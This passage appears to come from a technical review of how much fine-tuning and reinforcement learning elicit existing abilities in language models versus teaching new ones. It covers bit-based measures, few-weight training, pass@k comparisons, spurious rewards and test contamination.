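*Bits That Count*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, appears to be the full account of this work. It reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example sometimes brings out much of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments linked the difference between eliciting and teaching to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

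A single example can supply more than one bit, even if the answer is only "yes" or "no". Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 possible rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. If the answer is "yes", it supplies 10 bits and leaves only that rule. If the model already has the skill, this much information may be enough to identify which of its abilities the task requires.

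These experiments are good evidence that existing knowledge makes EDL small. They are weaker evidence that a small EDL indicates existing knowledge, because learning some new skills also produces a small EDL. In the model with K concepts, EDL approaches K × Δ as training continues. For six new concepts worth 1.5 bits each, that would be only 9 bits, less than the 15 bits in the earlier example of fast learning.

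So the amount of information in the skill matters. A model that can name the capitals of a hundred countries after absorbing 15 bits from training must have known most of them already. But a rule for telling which pair of magnets pulls harder could fit in 15 bits, so the model may have learned it from the examples.

### How few weights can change

A different approach is to freeze almost the whole model and see how much a few weights can do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, measures the share of the fine-tuning gain that survives:

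share recovered = (score with few weights − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score).

Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of the gain. Training thousands to tens of thousands, a tiny fraction of a model with billions of weights, recovered 95%. The paper found a similar S-shaped relationship across tasks and model sizes. These counts are upper bounds on how many weights must be trained for a task, since a better choice of weights might achieve the same gain with fewer.

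Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, 100 weights hold about 200 bits. Picking one capital out of about 190 takes 7.6 bits, so these weights could store only about 26 capitals. If training only these 100 weights let a model answer questions on thousands of facts, nearly all of those facts would have to come from the frozen weights. This argument doesn't apply to a short rule, which could easily fit into 100 weights.

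Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion weights, on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds a small change to it:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V contain the strongest directions of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share. In the smallest of the main experiments, training adjusted just 13 numbers for the whole network, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each.

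The team compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions. These are the scores on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Supervised training needed an update 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training makes the model imitate the wording of each solution as well as its mathematics. The reward in reinforcement learning carries at most one bit per solution, but that bit only indicates whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning also depends on the model getting some problems right by itself, so it tends to strengthen skills the model already has.

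The team theorizes that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Thirteen numbers are too few to store a course in arithmetic. But the 15-point gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the same model a score of 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, a figure taken from a different study. In that table, a model with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. If the two baselines differ because of the prompt or the way answers are extracted, much of the larger gain could come from learning the test's requirements.

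Harder problems leave more room for improvement. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%. Full training reached 78.2%, so training 13 numbers achieved about three quarters of the gain from full training, though the untrained and fully trained scores again come from the other study.

The result is also limited as evidence about pretraining, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained further on instructions before this experiment began. Its mathematical skill could have come from that stage as easily as from pretraining. Qwen models also needed only about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and the team notes that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

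Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used models without instruction training for most of *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They used reinforcement learning to train a random selection of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Training 1% of the weights worked about as well as training all of them. The choice of weights hardly mattered, since nearly all of 20 random selections succeeded. Training about 0.05% of the weights (770,000 in the larger model) still worked, but results were much worse at 0.01% (150,000).

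In this experiment, 150,000 weights were too few, even though 13 numbers had a large effect in the other. The models here were smaller, and Morris and colleagues found that smaller models need larger updates. TinyLoRA's numbers also act through the network's own strongest directions, whereas a randomly chosen weight affects only one connection. Some runs with few weights failed because reinforcement learning became unstable. The number of weights needed therefore depends heavily on the model and the training method, so it doesn't measure the skill alone.

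Weight counts may also separate elicited and taught skills less sharply than bits do. In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, training a small set of added weights began to perform worse than full fine-tuning at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight for elicited skills, but only above 1 bit per weight for taught ones. At those rates, the 15-bit skill would need 150 to 1,500 weights and the 7,500-bit skill at most 7,500, so a 500-fold difference in bits would shrink to a 5- to 50-fold difference in weights.

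### How few examples are enough

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The version with 32 billion weights became substantially better at reasoning, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion improved only slightly or got worse. Training a very small set of added weights also worked on the large model, so the model's improvement didn't depend on having more weights to adjust. The paper suggests that larger models already have part of a general reasoning ability.

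That interpretation is reasonable, but larger models may simply learn new things from fewer examples. The smaller models' loss on held-out solutions improved even where their test scores did not, so they had evidently become better at predicting the text of such solutions without becoming better at solving problems. An EDL calculated over every word of the solutions would count that improvement as absorbed information.

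The 29 solutions were too few for the small Qwen models, but models of that size can learn to reason with more training or a different method. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) report in *Tina* that a 1.5-billion-weight model reached strong reasoning performance after reinforcement learning on a small set of added weights.

A more direct way to study elicitation is to train a model on answers it generated itself, since these can't add facts the model lacks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of answers that don't contradict each other and where the model can predict each one from the others. Training on these answers worked as well as training on correct ones for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

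Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to this with simpler methods in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In their version of GSM8K, a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion weights judged whether a proposed solution was right instead of solving the problem itself. Even four examples with random judgements in the prompt raised its accuracy by about 10 points. Those judgements carried no information about which solutions were right, so the examples must have helped by showing the task and the form of the answer.

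Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples that the model had labelled itself gave 91% to 99% of the gain from correct labels on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a set of human preferences between replies. With about 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by around 10 points more. The model's own labels gave a smaller improvement or none, and in some runs accuracy fell to 50–55%. The team concludes that larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new as well as eliciting what it had already learned.

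The result for 2,000 examples is strong evidence of elicitation on GSM8K, where the only outside help was a rule that two different numerical answers can't both be right. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct labels, which could have leaked information into the training.

The extra 10 points are harder to interpret. Correct labels could teach the model something new, or they could make it use what it knows more consistently. A model's own labels repeat its mistakes, so adding more of them may not help even if the model has the skill but applies it unreliably. The numbers of examples apply only to these tasks and models, so they don't show that fine-tuning in general starts to teach models something new between 2,000 and 30,000 examples.

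### Facts a model half knows

Researchers can test whether a model already knows a single fact before training, then see whether that knowledge predicts how fast the model learns it. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, the model's most likely answer was correct for 2.8% of the terms. They also sampled 50 answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right.

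The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn the codes with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn the others. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. When more than 10% of the random answers were right, a single pass was enough on average. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the team allowed for how common the terms and codes were in medical literature. At a typical point in training, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a code with latent knowledge as one without.

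The head start can be measured in bits. This medical vocabulary has 18,961 concepts, so a model that guessed evenly among their codes would need 14.2 bits to specify the right one. A model that already gives the right code a probability of 1 in 50 needs only 5.6 bits.

The team also trained the model on 400 gene-related codes from a second vocabulary and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. It gave the right code for 22 of these at some point during training. Such codes are nearly arbitrary, so learning some of them could hardly teach the model the rest. Almost all the successes came from the roughly 40 terms of which the model had latent knowledge, which makes them a clear case of elicitation.

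But the 20-pass experiment also shows that a model can learn some unfamiliar facts quickly, so the time it takes to learn one fact doesn't reveal whether it already half knew it. The model learned about 70% of the codes for which 50 samples had found no latent knowledge, and the average difference in speed between these and the half-known codes was only about fourfold. The real difference is probably larger, because the model had still not learned the other 30% when training ended.

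### When the training method changes the count

EDL depends on the training method. Suppose a model learns a skill from 10 questions, with an EDL of 15 bits. At a tenth of the learning rate, the same model might need 100 questions to learn the same skill, and the EDL would be 150 bits. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently a method extracts information, and recommend keeping the method fixed in comparisons. That removes the most obvious problem, but a fixed learning rate may still suit one model better than another.

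Batch size has a similar effect. The model can't improve until the first update, so every question in the first batch counts at the starting loss. If the excess is 1.5 bits per question, a first batch of 128 adds 192 bits to the total, even if one example would have been enough to bring out the skill.

Skills that are partly old and partly new cause a different difficulty. Suppose the loss again falls from 2 bits to 0.5 over 10,000 questions. This time, the first 10 questions elicit an existing skill and remove 1 bit, and the other 0.5 bits disappear evenly over the whole run as the model learns something new. EDL is

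10 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,510 bits.

Two thirds of the improvement came from the existing skill, but more than 99% of the bits came from teaching, so the total would make this look like a taught skill. A graph of the loss during training would be more informative than any single number because it would show the early drop and the long decline separately.

Punnett squares are a likely example of a mixed skill. One model might already be able to read the letters in the grid but not know what a dominant gene does, while another might have to learn both. EDL and the final score don't show which parts a model was missing.

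### What the STEM experiment would have needed to record

Accuracies before and after training aren't enough to calculate EDL for CLIP. It would take a record of the training itself:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The probability CLIP gave to the right option on each training question, just before first training on it | Gives the losses to add up |
| The finished model's average loss on held-out questions, by skill | Gives the loss to subtract |
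| The skill, order and batch of each training question | Allows a separate EDL for each skill |
| Several training-set sizes, each with several seeds | Shows how EDL per question changes and how much it varies by chance |

The loss that CLIP minimised during training may not be the right one for this measurement. If the team kept CLIP's original method, the model had to match each picture to one of all the texts in the batch. Giving every option equal probability produces a loss of 7 bits with 128 texts, but only 1 bit with a question's two options. An experimenter should therefore calculate the loss over the question's own options, whatever loss the training uses.

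Zero-shot CLIP's overconfidence would inflate the result too. Rescaling its similarities on a separate set of questions before training would remove most of this effect. A run with shuffled answers would then show how much remained.

The learning rate could also skew the results, because Shen and colleagues raised it gradually over the first tenth of training. In a run of 100,000 questions, CLIP would train on about 10,000 before the rate reached its full value. Even a skill that CLIP already had could then appear to take thousands of questions to bring out. A constant learning rate and a small batch would give a fairer measurement.

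Even the smallest few-shot run would also have too many questions to show the rise in EDL per question that marks a taught skill. It has one question per skill, so if each of the 351 mathematics skills were a single concept, it would already cover all of them. Runs on 50, 100 and 200 mathematics questions would show more. Other researchers could do these runs by retraining CLIP and testing it on the public validation questions.

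Even without new runs, we can roughly estimate the most that the few-shot training could have taught. The dataset's questions have two, three or four options, so a model that guesses with well-calibrated confidence has an average loss of about 1.4 bits per question. Sixteen questions can therefore supply at most about 23 bits per skill. That is too little to teach the names of dozens of logos, but enough to single out one rule from about 8 million.

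For simple rules, EDL would quantify the results of the control with reversed answers. If CLIP needed 3 bits to learn that closer magnets pull harder and 15 bits to learn that they pull more weakly, pretraining had probably made the true rule easier to learn.

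## Sampling many answers before and after training

Repeated sampling can reveal an ability that a single answer doesn't show. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used it to find medical codes that a model had partly learned, and it also works for school mathematics. The experimenter gives the pretrained model the same problem many times and checks whether it ever gets the right answer. If it does, later training may only have made an existing ability more reliable.

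### Pass@k

A language model can write a different solution each time because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that is right 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@128 of about 92%.

Experimenters have to estimate this, since they don't know p. Making exactly k attempts gives only a yes or no for each problem, which is a noisy result. They usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones and calculate

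pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With 2 right answers in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. This estimate is unbiased. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%, and that method gives results that are too low on average.

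Pass@k is useless for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing gets a pass@10 of 94% with four options and 99.9% with two. Almost every question in the STEM dataset would count as solved, whatever the model knew. Pass@k suits problems where the model has to write out an answer, like those in GSM8K.

Guessing can affect scores even on AIME, an American high-school competition used in many of these experiments. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would solve 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each (k = 256) and 64% with 1,024.

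An average pass@k also depends on how a model's successes are spread over the problems. Suppose a trained model always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 40. The model it started from can solve 80 of the 100, but each only 10% of the time. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets, while the original model scores 8% with one attempt, 52% with ten and 80% with a hundred.

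### Models before and after reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

For mathematics, the base models were Llama-3.1-8B and pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights. The team tested them on six sets of problems, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They also tested programming and problems with pictures, after removing the multiple-choice questions. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with or passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues received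 a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS 2025 for this work.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones. These are the percentages solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
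| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled pass@1 on new problems but lowered pass@256 by 5 points. In general, though, it is safer to say that the base model caught up with the trained models when given many samples than that it passed them. When the team tried six reinforcement learning methods, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256.

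On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If the two models were equally capable, the four problems that only one of them solved would still all favour the same model one time in eight, so the overlap is more informative than the difference in totals.

The team also argues that the trained model's solutions are ones the base model would already write. They took 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two AIME problems and measured how predictable the wording was to the base model. It was about as predictable as the wording of the base model's own more typical solutions. But this measure is an average over tokens, so a solution can score well even if the base model would almost never write it. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 40 of them a probability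 of one half and the rest a probability of 1. The average penalty would be just 0.04 bits per token, yet the base model would write that exact solution about once in a trillion attempts. It might still reach the answer with different wording, so only sampling can show how often it solves the problem.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right number through mistaken reasoning, and the more attempts it gets, the more likely this is to happen at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and a smaller language model checked each solution's reasoning several times.

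Under this stricter rule, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, and there was none on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. On 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, at least one solution was sound. The same was true of 5 out of 6 of the hardest AIME 2024 problems, leaving out one unclear case. So the base model's rare successes aren't all luck, but a handful of AIME problems is too few to show how much of the lead at k = 1,024 comes from luck. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but their automatic checker makes mistakes and may work better on the trained model's style.

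They also offer a proof that rewarding right answers encourages sound reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, then divides by the standard deviation σ. The expected result is

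(1 − c)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning.

The proof convincingly shows that training favours sound reasoning if α is greater than β, but the model must already produce some sound reasoning for training to favour. It therefore explains how an ability becomes more reliable rather than how a new one appears.

### Longer training and new combinations

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves if training continues for long enough. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the models had explored much. Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

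The falling pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' longest run doesn't refute this. At 128 problems per step, its 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 mathematics problems, so the training was longer but lacked the variety of subjects that Liu's team thought necessary.

Others have used invented tasks, where the experimenter knows what the model learned beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual operations on strings of letters. If one operation reverses a string and another doubles every letter, for example, a combination does both. Reinforcement learning on combinations taught the model to carry out ones it hadn't seen, including longer ones, but training it to predict the next token on the same data did not. Reinforcement learning on the individual operations alone didn't teach the model to combine them.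 The paper also found that base models caught up at large k only on tasks they already did fairly well.

Similar results have come from mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on two skills tested separately but usually failed problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising skills separately may not be enough, and that practising them together also improves each one.

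*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. Its models could already solve the individual parts of an algebra problem, and were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. They improved only if earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those, the longer chains may have been so hard at first that the models almost never earned a reward.

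*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026) gives the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add a new ability. In pretraining, a small model learned rules for rewriting symbols from data that the experimenters fully controlled. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. It still built its solutions from the rules it had learned in pretraining, so whether this is a new ability depends partly on whether combining old skills counts as one.

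### Borrowing a few tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what reinforcement learning changes inside a solution. The researchers trained Qwen3 models and built a hybrid of each base model and its trained version. Both models receive the same unfinished solution. When their most likely next tokens differ, the hybrid takes the next token from the trained model. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. The trained model supplies only about 4% of the tokens.

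These are the percentages of 120 AIME problems solved:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

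Both base models again caught up with their trained versions by k = 256. At that point, the smaller hybrid beat its trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the interval for that difference just includes zero. A hybrid can therefore keep the trained model's better choices without its narrower range of solutions, at least when there is enough compute to run both models.

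Some of the gain was clearly elicitation. The trained model always began with "Alright". Making the 4-billion-weight base model start the same way raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training, and this must be elicitation since one word can't teach mathematics. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, lowered its score to 4.5%. Most of the gain from training came from later choices that depended on the problem, and the experiment can't show whether the base model already had the ability to make them.

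*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that an average pass@k hides which problems a model gets worse at after training. It sorts problems by how well the base model does on them, from easy to out of reach. The serious losses are on problems that the base model solves occasionally and the trained model no longer solves.

### Random rewards and remembered problems

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, the rewards may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model whose pretraining emphasised mathematics. It scored about 49% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning.

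| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half the solutions, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. But they produced almost three quarters as much improvement as correct rewards. The effect depended heavily on the model, and Llama and OLMo models improved little with random rewards or got worse.

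Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a bias in GRPO, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, often to within 20% of its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85, for which the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't reach 1.02, so only the lower limit takes effect, and with random rewards the token tends to become more likely. At a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the bias largely disappears. Training with random rewards can therefore strengthen habits that a model already has.

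One such habit was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, even though the model couldn't run it. The share of solutions with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. At those rates, using code every time would have added only about 12 points, so the habit probably doesn't explain the whole 21.4-point gain.

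Wu and colleagues think the model had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the test problems in pretraining.

They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on those. Accurate rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards didn't, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it. With accurate rewards, Qwen's average score passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. That suggests training did more than make the model more reliable, but in the pass@k experiments, base models needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with trained ones.

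The arithmetic test doesn't prove that memory caused the whole gain on MATH-500, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. Part of the gain probably came from adapting to the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the standard chat format than without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly say that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, report lower starting scores than standard tests give. They argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few examples in the prompt.

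The question was still open in late 2026. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination as an explanation because its training problems aren't in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but Wu and colleagues' main evidence concerns the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes a third explanation, in which strong models, including ones other than Qwen, benefit from random rewards even without the GRPO bias. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to measure how much existing ability training can bring out. That could work well, provided the test problems are new to the model.

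Memorisation also weakens the pass@k evidence, since a model that has seen a problem may eventually recall its answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested, could reproduce the rest for about a fifth of the problems. But they also found that Llama base models caught up with their trained versions, and Llama showed far fewer signs of having memorised the problems, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

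### What one success in a thousand means

A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability. With an astronomical number of attempts, even a model that picked tokens at random would eventually produce a correct answer to every question. The claim that a model could already answer a question before training is therefore meaningful only with a stated number of attempts and a way to rule out luck.

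A model with a success rate of one in a thousand needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Random guessing on AIME has the same success rate, so a single right answer at that rate is almost no evidence of skill unless the reasoning is sound.

Even when the reasoning is sound, very different models can have the same success rate. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. Raising its accuracy to 90% per step would raise its success rate to 35%, which could fairly be called making an existing ability reliable. Another model might do nine steps perfectly but find the idea for the tenth only once in a thousand attempts, so for practical purposes it lacks that idea.

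How the model is used also matters. Someone with a program that recognises correct solutions could run the model a thousand times and keep the one that works. A pupil who wants help with homework has no such program and would have to pick the right answer out of a thousand.

Reinforcement learning may also miss such a rare success. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.8%. Over the 29 passes in Yue and colleagues' longest run, that chance would be about 21% if the model didn't improve.

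### What supervised fine-tuning can add

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a fact or method that it would never have produced by itself, because the training data contains the answer. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned version solved more problems than the base model at every number of samples per problem (k) they tested, while their reinforcement-trained models did not.

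They conclude that the stronger model's solutions introduced new patterns of reasoning. That is likely, but pass@k can't prove it. If training raised the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the problem would look newly solvable at k = 256, even though the base model could already solve it on rare attempts.

Supervised fine-tuning can also give feedback on each step. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of this with a simple mathematical model, in which a learner makes T decisions in a row and gets each one right with probability P. If reinforcement learning rewards the learner only when all the decisions are right, it receives a reward with probability P^T. With ten decisions and P = 1/2, that is about one in a thousand, so learning stalls at first. Supervised fine-tuning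 corrects each decision separately and starts working immediately. In the model, a period of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning shortened the stall. The same effect appeared in a small OLMo 2 model trained on GSM8K.

Supervised fine-tuning isn't better at teaching everything, though, as Yuan and colleagues' experiments with string operations show. A model that copies correct solutions may learn the steps without learning to combine them in new ways.

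CLIP's fine-tuning on the STEM dataset was supervised, so CLIP could learn from questions it would always have got wrong by itself. Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities more reliable, that wouldn't show CLIP already had the skills it gained from fine-tuning.

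## Why the gaps are smaller in newer models

Fine-tuning on school questions raised CLIP's average score by about 22 points, but newer models often gain much less from this kind of training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 56 pretrained language models on exam-style questions. Many of the older models started at chance and gained 10 points or more, while models trained after November 2023 gained comparatively little.

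The newer models also had higher scores to begin with. The team attributes most of this difference to practice with similar questions, which developers had begun to mix into pretraining, rather than to the models learning more from pretraining in general.

### Leaked questions and practice questions

Test questions sometimes end up in a model's training data, for instance because someone posted them on a website that the developers later collected. Researchers call this contamination, or leakage. A model that has memorised the answers scores higher on those questions without being any better at the subject.

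Training on the test task means training on data that resembles a test's task but doesn't include the test's own questions. It is like a pupil preparing for an exam by working through ten years of past papers, rather than by seeing the exam paper in advance, which would be a leak.

The developers of Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data, which pairs requests with good replies, in pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 took a less direct approach, using test scores to choose between different mixtures of pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They also doubt that anyone could police them, since existing methods for detecting what a model has seen in training only partly work.

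Writing new test questions prevents leaks but doesn't remove the advantage of practice. GPQA's developers restrict access to its questions, and MuSR was new at the time, so the organisers of a well-known leaderboard thought that neither test was likely to have leaked. After adjusting for the amount of computation used in pretraining, newer models still scored about 1.5 points higher than older ones on both tests. When every model got the same practice, the differences shrank to 0.2 points or less.

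Reworded copies of test questions, like those in Olmo 3's training data, fall somewhere between the two.

### Old and new models at equal compute

To compare models fairly, the team estimated the computation used to pretrain each one as 6 × weights × tokens. By this measure, Llama 2 70B (2 trillion tokens) used 8.4 × 10²³ operations and Llama 3 8B (15 trillion tokens) used 7.2 × 10²³, so the two are close to equal although one has almost nine times as many weights. The team then fitted

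A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches cₑ, then rises by α for each further unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The last term, ε, is noise.

The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team chose November 2023 because developers began mentioning the new pretraining practices in their reports around then. Moving the date by two months either way did not change the pattern.

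Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models with three passes over the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Both differences then fell to about half a point, too small to be statistically significant.

This makes leaked questions an unlikely cause of the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning the older models on other questions can't teach them any answers the newer ones have memorised, so if leaks had caused the lead, it should have remained after fine-tuning.

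To recreate the newer models' lead, the team also fine-tuned the larger older models on the same data, in a single pass, and compared them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the difference.

In another check, a classifier trained to tell old models from new ones by their compute and score was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores, where guessing would give 50%. After the older models had trained on 64,000 practice examples, its accuracy fell to about 52% on both tests.

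### ARC in two formats

The clearest evidence about what the newer models had learned comes from ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with four options. The usual way to score it is to rank the options by the likelihood of their text. The team scored it that way and then again with lettered options, as in MMLU. They did the same with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These are the sizes of the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in points:

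| Test | How the model answers | Before identical fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Ranking the option text | 0.1 | |
| ARC | Naming a letter | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Ranking the option text | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag | Naming a letter | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Ranking the option text | 0.8 | |
| MMLU | Naming a letter | 7.3 | 0.5 |

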